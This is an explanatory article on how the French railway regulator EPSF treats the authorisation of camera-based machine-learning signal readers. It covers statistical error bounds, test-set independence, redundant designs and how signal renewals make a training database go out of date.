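# How an out-of-date training database voids a machine-learning model's demonstrated accuracy in safety-critical systems

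## Trained models that read railway signals and the French regulator's warning

A machine-learning model is a computer program with numerical settings, called parameters, that a training procedure works out from examples. Engineers use such models for tasks that nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as recognising objects in camera images. If the task affects safety, an authority will want to know how often the model errs before allowing it into service. The evidence for that error rate comes from examples collected in the past. If the scene in front of the camera later changes, the evidence describes conditions that no longer hold, even though the model has not changed.

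The French railway safety authority, the Établissement public de sécurité ferroviaire (EPSF), warns of this problem in *Artificial intelligence* (23 October 2023), a note on the conditions for authorising trained models in trains and trackside installations. For a train that reads signals by camera, the training is no longer valid once the equipment on the line stops looking like the equipment in the training images.

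### What a driver does at a signal

SNCF Réseau is the infrastructure manager for most of the French network. Its *Dispositions complémentaires à l'annexe VII de l'arrêté du 19 mars 2012* (2026), the operating rules in force since 14 June 2026, says a driver must try to recognise each signal from as far away as possible and keep watching it until the train has passed. If the weather makes signals hard to see, the driver should slow down enough to read them with certainty. A repeater in the cab or the sound of detonators on the track backs up some signals, but these are only aids. Safety rests essentially on direct observation, and a missing or broken repeater never excuses a driver who disobeyed a signal.

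Except in certain tunnels, the lights are grouped on an oblong or circular black board with a white border. Each combination has a name and a response prescribed by ministerial order. EPSF (2023) publishes a consolidated text of the order from 2016, which has since been amended. At a *carré* (two red lights) or a *sémaphore* (one red light), the driver must stop before the signal. At an *avertissement* (a steady yellow), the driver must be ready to stop before a carré or sémaphore further on. At a flashing green, trains with a speed limit above 160 km/h must slow to that speed by the next signal board. For other trains, it means the same as a steady green.

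The driver therefore sees the signal first and then applies a rule, and software can take over each step separately. A camera films the track ahead. A trained classifier, a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of categories, outputs the indication to which it assigns the highest probability. A conventional program then looks up the rule for that indication and controls traction and brakes. A single image can't show that a light is flashing, so the software has to compare successive frames to detect it.

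EPSF mostly analyses this arrangement, in which the trained model supplies an essential piece of information and a separate program decides. It sets aside models that make the safety decision themselves because they need more study. It also treats models that advise a person separately, such as a system that looks for cracks in rails and proposes maintenance. A maintenance engineer can question a crack report if the system produces one, but on a driverless train nobody checks the classifier's output before the train acts on it.

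*Machine learning algorithm in railway safety critical applications*, a conference paper by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues at EPSF, compares autonomous mainline trains with automatic metros to explain why signal reading is hard to authorise. Automatic metros have run since the 1980s in Kobe and Lille, but they depend on a dedicated communication system, with equipment both on the train and along the track. An autonomous mainline train could use existing tracks without modification, but it would have to get its instructions from lights designed for human eyes.

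### How a model learns to read signals

Engineers can establish the safety of conventional railway software largely by checking its rules. If the rules are complete and correctly coded, the output will be correct. EPSF points out that a trained model can give a wrong answer even when its code is faultless, because the answer depends on parameters whose values no human designer chose. The safety case must therefore cover the model's training as well as its code.

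These models are trained by supervised learning. People collect images of signals and label each one with the correct answer, and this labelled collection is the training database. The training program runs the model on an image, compares the output with the label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce any error. It goes through the database many times. Developers keep a separate set of labelled images, the test set, out of training and use it afterwards to estimate how often the model errs on images that had no influence on its parameters. An error rate measured on the training database would be misleadingly low, since the model may have fitted the peculiarities of those images.

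EPSF illustrates what can go wrong with a classifier that has to recognise a "path clear" signal. Every image the train could meet can be treated as a point on a map, with a line separating the clear signals from everything else. The exact position of this line is unknown. The trained model approximates it, and the gap between the approximation and the true line has several sources. The type of model may be unable to follow the true line closely. Training may stop at a local minimum, where the parameters are better than any similar set but not the best available, which is a known difficulty with deep neural networks. The training database may also fail to represent the situations that occur in service, leaving some regions of the map without examples. This last defect can grow after the train enters service, even if the software doesn't change.

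### Authorising the whole train

French and European procedures authorise a complete vehicle or a complete fixed installation, so a manufacturer cannot obtain an authorisation for the classifier alone. EPSF sees no reason to create a separate category for equipment that contains a trained model. A good argument for this approach is that the danger of an error depends on how the rest of the train responds to it.

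EPSF's example is an obstacle detector with six possible outputs. For "human", "animal", "tree" or "rock", the train makes an emergency stop. For "no obstacle" it carries on, and for "smoke" it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed to avoid stopping beside a fire. Mistaking a person for a tree does no harm, since the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could kill. The safety demonstration therefore needs the accuracy of particular outputs, not one average over all of them. The same holds for signals. A classifier that confuses a carré with a sémaphore still stops the train, though what the driver may do next differs, while one that reads a carré as green sends the train past a stop signal.

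The basic legal rule is non-regression, meaning that a new or modified subsystem must not lower the overall safety level of the railway. French engineers call it GAME, from *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"). Under Regulation (EU) 402/2013, the European rules on railway risk assessment, an applicant can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised standards, comparing the system with a similar one already proved safe under the same conditions, or estimating the risk explicitly. In 2023 EPSF knew of no requirement on machine learning in the French interoperability specifications or national rules, and it regards explicit estimation as the usual route for disruptive technology. An applicant with a signal-reading system would presumably have to take that route and put numbers on the risk.

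The regulation also sets numerical design targets, which EPSF quotes. If the failure of a function could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the designer need not reduce the risk further once the probability of failure is as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. If it could directly cause a critical accident, the next grade down, the threshold is 10⁻⁷ per hour. These targets correspond to one failure in about 114,000 years and 1,140 years of continuous running, respectively.

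An applicant may use a less strict target than these by demonstrating that it would maintain the existing level of safety in the country concerned, and EPSF concludes that non-regression is the real minimum. The obvious comparison for a model that reads signals would be the human driver, but EPSF gives no figure for how often drivers misread signals. The targets also apply to a function of the train, so other sensors may help meet them. That helps less in the case EPSF concentrates on, where the classifier is the only subsystem that supplies the information. Test results are also expressed in errors per image, while the regulation's targets are in failures per hour, so comparing them requires a separate calculation.

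### Accuracy with an expiry date

EPSF calls an output "accurate" if it corresponds to what is expected and arrives soon enough for its use. A train at 160 km/h covers about 44 metres every second, so a correct signal reading that comes too late for braking counts as an error. The French text uses the word *justesse*, which EPSF chose to distinguish the idea from the established terms of dependability engineering.

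EPSF wants the applicant to give a maximum probability for each wrong output that could lead to a hazard. The figure holds within a stated scope of use, which covers conditions such as top speed, daylight, snow and fog, and any constraints that the operator or maintainer must respect. The accuracy level is "guaranteed as long as the training database remains valid". The French original, EPSF's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), refers to the *péremption* of the database, a word also used for the expiry of food and medicine.

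Conventional signalling software also depends on assumptions about its surroundings, but its designers can list many of them. Many of a trained classifier's assumptions come from the choice of training images, and the people who chose the images may not have noticed them. For example, if every signal in the database has the same type of board, the model may depend on that board even though this dependence appears nowhere in the code.

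In the English version of EPSF's example, the training loses its validity if the "signal gantries" in the database no longer match those on the railway. An English-speaking reader will picture a steel bridge over the tracks. The French text uses *châssis des signaux* and later *un nouveau châssis pour les feux ferroviaires*, which Boucault and colleagues translate as a "new chassis for railway lights". A *châssis* is a frame or mounting. Z21's *Carré C [CFH] (SNCF)*, a data sheet from a maker of model-railway controls, uses *châssis-écran* for the board that holds the lamps, with types A, C, F and H. A hobby supplier is weak evidence for official usage, but *châssis* fits the black boards in SNCF Réseau's rules better than it fits an overhead structure.

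EPSF therefore probably meant the signal's housing, which makes the example more worrying. Replacing a gantry is a construction project that many people will hear about, but a new housing design could be introduced one signal at a time through ordinary renewal. The housing also directly surrounds the lights, in the part of the image the classifier has to work from. The change would hardly matter to a driver, because the lights and their meaning stay the same. Since the translation leaves some doubt, "signal gantry" in EPSF's example is best read broadly, as whatever equipment carries the lights.

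### What EPSF requires and what it leaves open

EPSF turns these concerns into four requirements, and the first two bear directly on ageing data. R1 requires the applicant to be able to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output, in a given scope of use. R2 requires a monitoring process to make sure this level lasts.

EPSF gives no method for either. Under R1, it asks how anyone can show that the training database represents real operating conditions, and how many tests would give a statistically meaningful result for the safety target. It asks how to design a model that demonstrably suits its function, and whether certification needs proof that training reached the optimum. It also asks whether the choice of programming language matters, whether the hardware should have a secure architecture (for instance, three computers of which two must agree), and whether anyone can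 monitor during operation that the subsystem's use is still appropriate.

Boucault and colleagues raise most of the same questions in their conference paper, but they take a position on how accuracy can be demonstrated. They find it hard to envisage a formal demonstration, meaning a mathematical proof, in the current state of the art, so they assume that the safety demonstration will be partly statistical. This affects R2 because a sample provides statistical evidence about the conditions it came from, but not, by itself, about a type of housing that nobody had yet installed.

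R2 is based on the observation that accuracy can fall in service because of changes on the train or outside it. On the train, sensors age, a replacement camera may have a different sensitivity, or a new windscreen may have a different tint. Outside, the "real space" may evolve beyond what the model can generalise to, and EPSF again gives the new signal housing as its example. A model may well read an unfamiliar housing correctly, but the operator has no demonstrated accuracy for that housing until somebody tests it.

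Under R2, EPSF leaves open whether the existing procedure for assessing changes to the railway is necessary and sufficient for changes upstream of the model, whether continuous monitoring of the real space is possible, and whether the certification needs periodic review. Part of the difficulty is organisational, because the infrastructure manager decides what a signal looks like but usually does not own or run the trains whose classifiers have to read it. Elsewhere in the note, EPSF asks applicants to describe how they will manage the expiry of the learning, again without prescribing a period.

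One of the remaining requirements sharpens the problem. R3 says that investigators must be able to reproduce what the model did after an incident. For that reason EPSF expects, at this stage, that developers will freeze the learning when the model enters service and that the train will record the model's input data. Freezing makes sense for an accident inquiry, and it also keeps the tested model and the model in service identical. But a frozen model cannot adjust to a new housing, so any adaptation has to come from people who notice the change and do something about it. (R4, the last of the four, concerns the skills and tools that people need to judge the model's output.)

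EPSF states in the note's foreword that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning" and presents the note as a first collection of thoughts, meant to start a discussion between machine-learning and railway safety specialists. The working group did consult people who know the field, including the Heudiasyc laboratory at Compiègne, the DEEL research project on dependable machine learning, and engineers from SNCF and the company Numalis. EPSF can say with authority what an authorisation file must contain, because it will examine the file, but it mostly raises questions about whether current techniques can meet R1 and R2.

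### Signal reading in 2026

Camera-based signal reading on main lines still appears to be in research and trials. Researchers have trained detectors on images filmed from the cabs of French trains, and the software runs fast enough for real-time use. It still makes mistakes in very poor light, with small and distant signals, on curves and in cluttered yards. The manufacturer Alstom announced field trials of autonomous regional trains for 2023. Automation was easier on metros, which have closed tracks, uniform rolling stock and no level crossings.

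The sources contain no evidence that any French train in regular service is controlled by a camera-based system. The notable authorisation cases in EPSF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* concern a reopened branch line, safety approvals for operators and a maintenance certificate. In its own work with artificial intelligence that year, EPSF tested a generative model on the text of a European signalling specification and ran a two-day data competition on weather-related accidents. A delegation from the Mitsubishi Research Institute also visited to discuss whether AI can be safety-grade. The report's chapters on innovation, regulation and international cooperation mention no revision of the 2023 note, and the published version still appears to be the first.

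## How a model's accuracy is demonstrated before it enters service

EPSF's requirement R1 calls for a maximum probability for each dangerous output of the model. Developers can't determine this probability from the model's parameters, so they estimate it from a sample, much as a factory estimates its defect rate by inspecting some of its products. They define the scope of use, collect labelled images from it and set some aside as the test set. Then they count the finished model's errors on that set and calculate how high the true error rate could be, given that count. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the images, since the calculation is short.

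### Specifying the images

A scope of use such as "main lines up to 160 km/h, day and night" doesn't specify which pictures to take. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for working that out from the scope. The team came from SNCF, Safran, Thales, Continental and the research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. Their worked example is a model that reads railway signals. It receives one colour image with a box around the signalling equipment and must output the state of the signal.

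The method produces three documents. A definition standard sets general rules for any safety-critical dataset, and its first version has about 50. A requirement specification applies those rules to one system and lists the features its images must cover. A verification plan gives a check for each requirement. The team insists on writing this plan before collecting images, because some checks need information that nobody can recover later.

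The height of the sun, for example, changes shadows and can cause lens flare. The plan is to calculate it for every image from the camera's position and the time, sort the images into bands by sun height, and compare the result with the distribution in the specification. The dataset fails if any band is off by more than 10%. This check is possible only if the camera recorded its position.

Knowing which features to specify is harder. "Day and night" implies a range of light levels, but a specification is unlikely to mention the phase of the moon. Drivers know from experience that speed and contrast affect how well they can read a signal. Temperature may affect a model's reading even though it doesn't affect a driver's. Picard and colleagues therefore trace the optical path from the lamp to the sensor and look for anything that could alter the image, such as rain, camera vibration or a banked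 track that tilts the signal in the picture.

This method is more systematic than asking experts for a list, but it can't prove that the list is complete. When the team writes the specification, the model may not exist yet, and nobody knows what it will be sensitive to. The paper acknowledges this limit and suggests refining the specification and the model together. It reports no error rate for a trained reader, so it doesn't show how much the checks improve either the model or the estimate of its accuracy.

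### Calculating the limit

A model that reads all 300 signals in a test set correctly may still have a true error rate of 0.5%. A model with that rate would, by chance, make no errors in about one such test in five.

If a model misreads a fraction p of all signals, it reads n independently chosen signals correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this comes to 4.9%. A model that errs once in a hundred signals would thus pass the test less than one time in twenty, and statisticians say that the test supports an upper limit of 1% at 95% confidence. Turning the formula round gives the number of error-free readings needed for any limit:

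n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A limit of 1% requires 299 readings, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ requires 29,956. For a small limit p, the number required is close to 3/p.

The 95% describes the test rather than the individual model, and means that a model worse than the limit would pass at most one test in twenty. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a limitation of the method that the limit is only ever correct up to a confidence the user has chosen. But raising that confidence takes relatively few extra readings. Going from 95% to 99.9% increases the number needed from 299 to 688, while lowering the error limit by a factor of ten instead increases it to about 3,000.

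Real tests usually turn up some errors. With k errors in n readings, the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i readings from n. When k = 0, the equation reduces to the formula above. Each error makes the test longer, as the following table shows. The table's last column comes from *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same limit to control policies trained by trial and error.

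| Errors found | Readings for a limit of 1% (95% confidence) | Readings for a limit of 0.01% (95% confidence) | Trials for a limit of 5% (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 29,956 | 45 |
| 1 | 473 | about 47,400 | 77 |
| 2 | 628 | about 63,000 | 105 |
| 3 | 773 | about 77,500 | 132 |

The limit can be well above the observed error rate. A table in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives a limit of 5.1% at 90% confidence for ten errors in 300 examples, an observed rate of 3.3%. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) rejects a common, simpler approximation because its true confidence level can be lower than the stated one in small samples, especially for rates near zero, which are the rates that matter in a safety case.

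EPSF wants a figure for each dangerous output, which multiplies the work. To set an upper limit on the probability that the model reads a carré as green, testers need 300 carrés, not just 300 signals of any kind. Trains mostly run under clear signals, so data collected in ordinary service will contain few carrés. Testers can collect extra ones and calculate a separate limit for each indication, as long as they weight each indication by its true frequency when they calculate an overall rate.

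### From errors per signal to failures per hour

The European design targets are in failures per hour. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the DEEL project, converts a model's error rate per case into failures per hour by counting how often the model has to give an answer. In its example, a pedestrian detector misses one case in a thousand. The detector fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour. The same model therefore fails 60 times as often per hour in the city.

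Suppose a train passes 30 signals an hour and any misreading counts as a failure. A target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour then allows about 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ errors per signal. The zero-error formula requires some 900 million independent readings without a mistake, which take 30 million hours to collect at 30 an hour. A hundred trains running day and night would need about 34 years. The stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires a hundred times as many readings and takes a hundred times as long.

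Counting only dangerous cases doesn't save time. If only one signal in ten could lead to a dangerous misreading, the test needs a tenth as many readings, but the train meets such signals only a tenth as often as signals in general. A better model doesn't save much time either. Even a model that made no errors would have to complete the 900 million readings, because the target determines the number of readings.

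A mathematical proof could shorten the testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers ordinary software with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per run, which would take about three billion test runs to demonstrate. If formal reasoning shows that the program is correct on all but a small share of its inputs, testers need to sample only that share, and the number of runs falls in proportion. This approach seems unavailable for signal images at present, since Boucault and colleagues found a formal demonstration hard to envisage.

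### Why the frames of a video are not separate tests

Because cameras produce images quickly, 30,000 readings look easy to collect. A camera that films at 25 frames a second and keeps each signal in view for ten seconds produces 250 images per signal, so 120 signals are enough. If the model reads all 30,000 images correctly, the formula gives a limit of 0.01% on its error rate.

But the 250 images show the same lamps in the same housing, in the same weather and against the same background, so if the model can read one, it can probably read the next. In the extreme case, where the model reads either all the images from an approach or none of them, the testers have effectively run only 120 tests. The limit is then about 2.5%, which is 250 times higher than the one they calculated.

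The effective sample size lies between the two. A standard correction from survey statistics estimates it by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ measures how strongly errors within an approach are correlated, from 0 to 1. The 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 240 independent ones at ρ = 0.5, and to fewer than 1,200 even at ρ = 0.1.

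Counting approaches instead of frames may still overstate the number of independent examples, because a train that passes the same signal every day sees the same housing each time. A test set with two designs of housing has only two examples of a housing, however many images it has of each. *SafeRestore* (2026) has the same problem in industrial inspection. One of its datasets has 399 images of only 50 objects, and the study keeps all the images of an object together. In one split that leaves 13 positive cases for certification, and even with no errors on them, the upper limit on the error rate would be 20.6%.

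Neighbouring frames cause a further problem if some go into the training set and others into the test set. The model has then practically seen the test images already, and Picard and colleagues warn that the measured accuracy will be too optimistic. This mistake is easy to make because their reader treats each image separately. Developers can avoid it by splitting the collection by signal, or better by line, before they extract individual frames.

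The train also has to act on one reading per signal, which it can get by combining many frames. Combining frames can correct errors that appear in only some of them, but not an error that persists through the whole approach, as a misreading caused by the housing might. The safety case should therefore give the error rate per signal, measured on the complete reader.

### Weaker targets for models in redundant systems

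No applicant can supply 30 million hours of faultless driving, so designers reduce how much they have to demonstrate for any single model. Delseny and colleagues compare the model's error rate with the risk that is acceptable for the system. If the error rate is much higher, stricter software engineering won't lower it enough, and the designers have to add a safeguard that works independently of the model. Thomas and Conrad (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. They consider the safety level that a single learned component can reach too low for most safety-critical uses, and they compensate through the system's architecture, for example with a conventional program that checks the model or a comparison with maps and satellite positioning.

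In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assess the risk of such a design for driverless freight trains with a top speed of 120 km/h. The target rate for the dangerous error, reporting a clear track when an obstacle is present, is 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assume that each camera channel misses 4% of obstacles. Developers can demonstrate a rate like that. If a channel's true miss rate is 3%, about 2,000 independent images would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 4%.

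In their design, two channels form a module, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the channels fail independently, both miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Three modules then feed a voter that brakes the train unless they all agree, so an obstacle gets through only if all six channels miss it, with a probability of about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. The authors assume two obstacles or spells of degraded images a day and arrive at 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, almost 300 times better than the target. (For a single module the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour where its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, but the slip doesn't affect the final figure.)

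Multiplying the channels' miss probabilities is valid only if the channels fail independently. At two encounters a day, the target allows a joint miss in about one encounter out of 830,000. If some kind of obstacle causes all six channels to miss more often than that, the system fails its target no matter how good the individual channels are.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for dependence between two channels. For each test image, they identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, then use a chi-squared test to check whether the pixels the two channels rely on are related. This can expose channels that work alike, but it is much weaker evidence that joint errors are as rare as one in 830,000, because two channels can rely on different pixels and still both fail on a small, dark object. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts this type of redundancy argument only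 for random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead.

The design would have more difficulty meeting its target for signals than for obstacles. At 30 signals an hour instead of two obstacles a day, the same six channels would produce about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, just missing the target even if the channels failed independently. They might not, because a new type of signal housing would appear in front of every camera at once.

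The German research project safe.trAIn has a much more modest objective. According to Thomas and Conrad, it regards a 1% probability of failure on demand as appropriate, meaning that the system may fail one in every hundred times it has to act. About 300 independent encounters without an error would demonstrate this at 95% confidence. The objective applies to detecting obstacles and people, where the human standard may not be high. Thomas and Conrad cite research suggesting that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. A 1% failure rate would be too high for reading signals, because the system would misread one about every three hours.

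### Testing for errors that no image has revealed

A test set can also miss an entire kind of scene that the model gets wrong. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this residual error, developed as part of the same work on freight trains. The paper compares it with plain random testing, which would need about 370,000 images to estimate an error rate of 4% to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. This is far more than the few hundred images in the earlier examples because the aim is to estimate a nonzero error rate within a narrow margin.

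They object to plain testing because nobody can justify treating the images as independent, which they call the "crucial problem". People choose obstacles that look different to them, but the network may process those obstacles in the same way. They propose instead to examine the inside of the network and divide the possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's answer. The testers then draw images at random, in batches large enough for every known class to appear in each batch. They count the missed obstacles and calculate a limit from the variation between batches.

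The paper's example of this uses invented inputs, since no public collection of real railway obstacles existed at the time. It assumes ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of missed obstacles and three classes of false alarms, so there are 330 classes of error to find. Working out how many images are needed to see every class is the coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets a child has to buy to complete a set of cards. On average it takes 52,617 images, so the example uses batches of 90,000. Five batches make 450,000 images and give an upper limit of 2.09% for an error rate of 2%.

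They then estimate how common an undiscovered class could be, assuming the worst, that the network misses every obstacle in it. In simulations, a class that made up one image in 10,000 appeared in every batch. A batch missed the class only when its share fell to one in 100,000, which they take as the upper limit. The zero-error formula gives almost the same limit without any analysis of the network, since a class absent from 450,000 independent images has a share of at most 0.7 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. Using the classes does give a better argument that the test exercised the whole network. The method is so far only a proposal, because the calculation shows how large a test would be but does not show that the method finds the classes of a real network.

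The report also follows a rule from ANSI/UL 4600 that counts a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, such as recognising a hat only because there is a face underneath. This rule would suit signal reading because a network that identified a carré from the shape of its board instead of its two red lights would fail the test even before anyone changed the board.

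### The test set, the training database and EPSF's guarantee

All these limits assume that the test examples are independent and come from the scope of use in the proportions found in service. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* assumes exact knowledge of the inputs that a program will meet, which nobody has for a railway. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) also points out that developers often have a stock of existing test cases that don't follow the modelled operating conditions. A set full of difficult scenes from earlier projects may be excellent for finding faults, but without reweighting it can't support an error rate for a particular line.

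The error count must also be correct, which requires knowing the true state of each signal and which way the model was wrong. Most calculations assume that these labels are correct, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives cautious limits for assessors who are unsure which types of failure occurred.

Developers can also spoil a good test set by using it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 models, each with a true error rate of 1%, on 300 signals and keep one that makes no mistakes. Each model has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes, so if the results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one model will do so. The chosen model's clean result therefore doesn't show that its error rate is below 1%. Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good has a similar effect, unless the testers use a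 limit designed for repeated checks, which requires somewhat more data.

None of these assumptions concerns the training database. It determines how good the model is, but developers can demonstrate the model's accuracy only on the test set. A model trained on a poor collection, or entirely on simulated images, can still have a valid error limit if the test set is representative, though the limit will probably be high. Even a model with an excellent training database has no demonstrated accuracy if its test images come from the wrong lines. Developers may even distort the training database on purpose, for instance by adding extra carrés so that the model learns them well.

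EPSF nevertheless says that the accuracy level holds as long as the training database "remains valid". Some mathematical results do use the error on the training data to bound the error in operation. Delseny and colleagues apply one of them to a deep network of moderate size and find that a margin of 10⁻⁵ would require about 10¹⁵ training examples. They call the approach correct in theory but intractable. Tighter results exist for some cases, but in practice an applicant's accuracy figure will come from a separate test.

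EPSF's warning is reasonable, although its wording, taken literally, refers to the wrong dataset. Developers normally draw the training and test sets from one collection, so if no image in that collection shows a new housing, the model hasn't learned it and the test hasn't covered it. Picard and colleagues state the requirement more exactly. Their standard requires representative data for learning, so that the model captures the right behaviour, and for evaluation, so that the measured performance is meaningful.

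The difference matters when someone tries to restore the guarantee. Adding pictures of the new housing to the training database would make it "valid" again in EPSF's sense, and retraining on them would probably improve the model. But the applicant would still have no error rate for the new housing until the retrained model had been tested on enough independent examples of it not used in training.

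## Changes that make a training database out of date

A signal-reading model receives an image x and must output the correct reading y. The pairs of images and correct readings that occur in train service follow a probability distribution, P(x, y). The training database and the test set are samples from an earlier version of that distribution, and any difference between the two versions is called a distribution shift. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

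In a covariate shift, the mix of images P(x) changes, but the correct reading of any given image, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, two red lights on EPSF's new signal housing still make a carré, but no image in the database looks quite like the new housing. Running more trains at night also causes a covariate shift, though a milder one, because the database probably has some night images already. Testers can give those images more weight when they calculate an error rate, but they can't correct for the new housing this way because there are no images of it to weight.

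In a label shift, the proportions of the correct readings, P(y), change, but each indication looks the same as before, so P(x | y) does not change. This happens if a line gets busier and trains meet more red signals. Suppose a model misreads 0.5% of reds and 0.01% of all other indications. If the share of reds rises from 5% to 10%, the overall error rate rises from about 0.035% to 0.059%. Separate limits for each indication, which EPSF asks for, would still be correct, but the train would misread twice as many reds per hour because it would meet twice as many.

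In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same image now requires a different answer. *Collision at Loversall Carr Junction*, an accident summary from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, explains that flashing yellow lights in Britain mean that the route through the junction ahead diverges and has a lower speed. If the rule-makers gave flashing yellow another meaning, a model trained to output "diverging route ahead" would be wrong on every flashing yellow, even in images identical to those in its database.

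### Signals that change beside the track

Replacing a signal's filament lamps with LEDs is the smallest documented change. Railway Gazette reported that Network Rail, the infrastructure manager for most of Great Britain, had approved an LED unit as a direct replacement. The unit fits into the existing signal head, and its maker, Howells, says that converting a four-light signal takes less than 15 minutes. LED signals have a stronger, more directed beam, so the light may look different to a camera from some angles. If the electronics pulse the current, an image with a short exposure could show the lamp as unlit.

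Signal housings have also changed. Unipart Rail's *Unipart Dorman Lightweight Signals, iLS and CLS LITE have now been designated*, a manufacturer's account of more than a decade of development, describes the first LED signals as having housings similar to the filament ones, so that they would fit existing structures. They had a spherical plastic cover under a protruding visor. A later model combines the head and post in one moulded plastic unit with a curved, angled front. The company wanted a self-cleaning signal, but the redesign also changed the part of the image that surrounds the lights. According to RailwayPeople's *Evolution or revolution?*, another LED design has an "eyebrow" of ten small lights around a quarter of the main one for viewing at close range, a feature missing from any training database that shows only plain round lights.

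Other changes cover a whole area at once. *Special Investigation*, a report by Britain's rail accident investigator, RAIB, records that new signalling came into use around Milton Keynes on 28 December 2008. Late the next evening, a driver waiting at Milton Keynes Central reported an irregular sequence of signals. The driver was questioning the signalling itself, so the case is not an example of a misreading. However, a database that was up to date on 27 December could have been wrong for the entire station area two days later.

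Railways also remove signals. RailTech's *Infrabel removes last mechanical semaphores in Belgium* (2019) reports the removal of the country's last two movable-arm signals from an industrial line near Mons. These are unrelated to the French red light called a sémaphore. Images of removed signals may remain in the test set even though trains on the network no longer encounter them. If the model reads these images more accurately than images of the remaining signals, the measured error rate will be lower than the error rate for signals still in use.

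Some lines are losing their lineside signals. In May 2025 the Northern City Line in London became the first commuter main line in Britain to run without them, according to Network Rail's *Our delivery plan for Digital Signalling* (2026). Drivers there get their instructions in the cab through the European Train Control System (ETCS). Infrabel, Belgium's infrastructure manager, plans to run pilot projects up to 2028 and remove lineside signals between 2029 and 2050. A camera-based signal reader has no use on such a line but may still be needed on the next. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, expects new systems to arrive at different rates across the network (*Command, Control and Signalling*, 2025). A train could therefore move in and out of the reader's scope of use during a single journey.

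### How often signals are replaced

British figures give a rough idea of how quickly signalling is replaced. *Conventional Signalling and Obsolescence Management* (2023), a review by the engineering consultancy GHD for the regulator and Network Rail, counts about 63,300 "signalling equivalent units" on the network, a measure that includes points and level-crossing connections as well as signals. Network Rail assumes it can renew 3,000 units a year, or 4.7% of the total, which would cover the network in 21 years. GHD doubts that Network Rail can sustain this rate. In 2013/14 Network Rail replaced 1,883 units.

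The network has 40,000 signals, according to Network Rail's *Our updated GB delivery plan for Control Period 7 (CP7)* (2026). If signals are renewed in proportion to other equipment, these two rates correspond to 1,200 to 1,900 signals a year, or three to five a day. The number that change in appearance could be lower, because a renewed signal may look like the old one, or higher, because a crew that swaps a filament lamp for an LED unit may not record a renewal.

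The pace of signalling renewal is also hard to predict. ORR's *Signalling market study* (2021) projected that 65% of external signalling assets would reach the end of their lives within 15 years, and that renewals might have to increase five- or sixfold. Since then, Network Rail has cut its planned spending on signalling renewals for 2024–2029 from £3.1 billion to £2.8 billion. ORR's *Annual assessment of Network Rail 2025 to 2026* says that digital signalling work has slipped beyond that period. ORR's *Asset management* says that late delivery of a new control technology also delayed resignalling projects at Cambridge, at Victoria and in the west of Scotland.

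These delays keep the equipment that a signal-reading model was trained on in use for longer, but the signalling can still change in the meantime. On the northern part of the West Coast main line, Network Rail now plans about £200 million of preparatory and life-extension work on the signalling. Such work could well leave old signals next to repaired and replaced ones. A developer who collected images for a new layout due in 2027 might also find the old layout still in use that year.

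### Changes on the train and in how it is used

The changes to cameras and windscreens that EPSF lists all cause covariate shifts, because they alter the image of a signal but not the signal itself. A new camera affects one train at every signal it passes, whereas a new signal housing beside the track affects every train at that one place. If an operator refits its whole fleet with a new model of camera, every image in service may differ from those in the database.

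Trains also move to other lines. Network Rail warns that its plans for fitting ETCS equipment could go wrong because fleets change routes when leases are renewed, service patterns change or operators pass older trains on. Trains with signal-reading cameras would move for the same reasons. The operator can see that a new line is outside the scope of use if the authorisation lists particular lines. But if the scope is defined only as "main lines up to 160 km/h", the new line may fall within it even though the developers never collected any images there.

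Raising train speed also changes the images. A camera that takes 25 frames a second and first captures a signal from 400 metres away records 360 images of it at 100 km/h, but only 225 at 160 km/h. At the higher speed, the system must also recognise the signal from further away, when its lights are smaller in the image. Running trains earlier or later in the day adds images taken in darkness or low sun.

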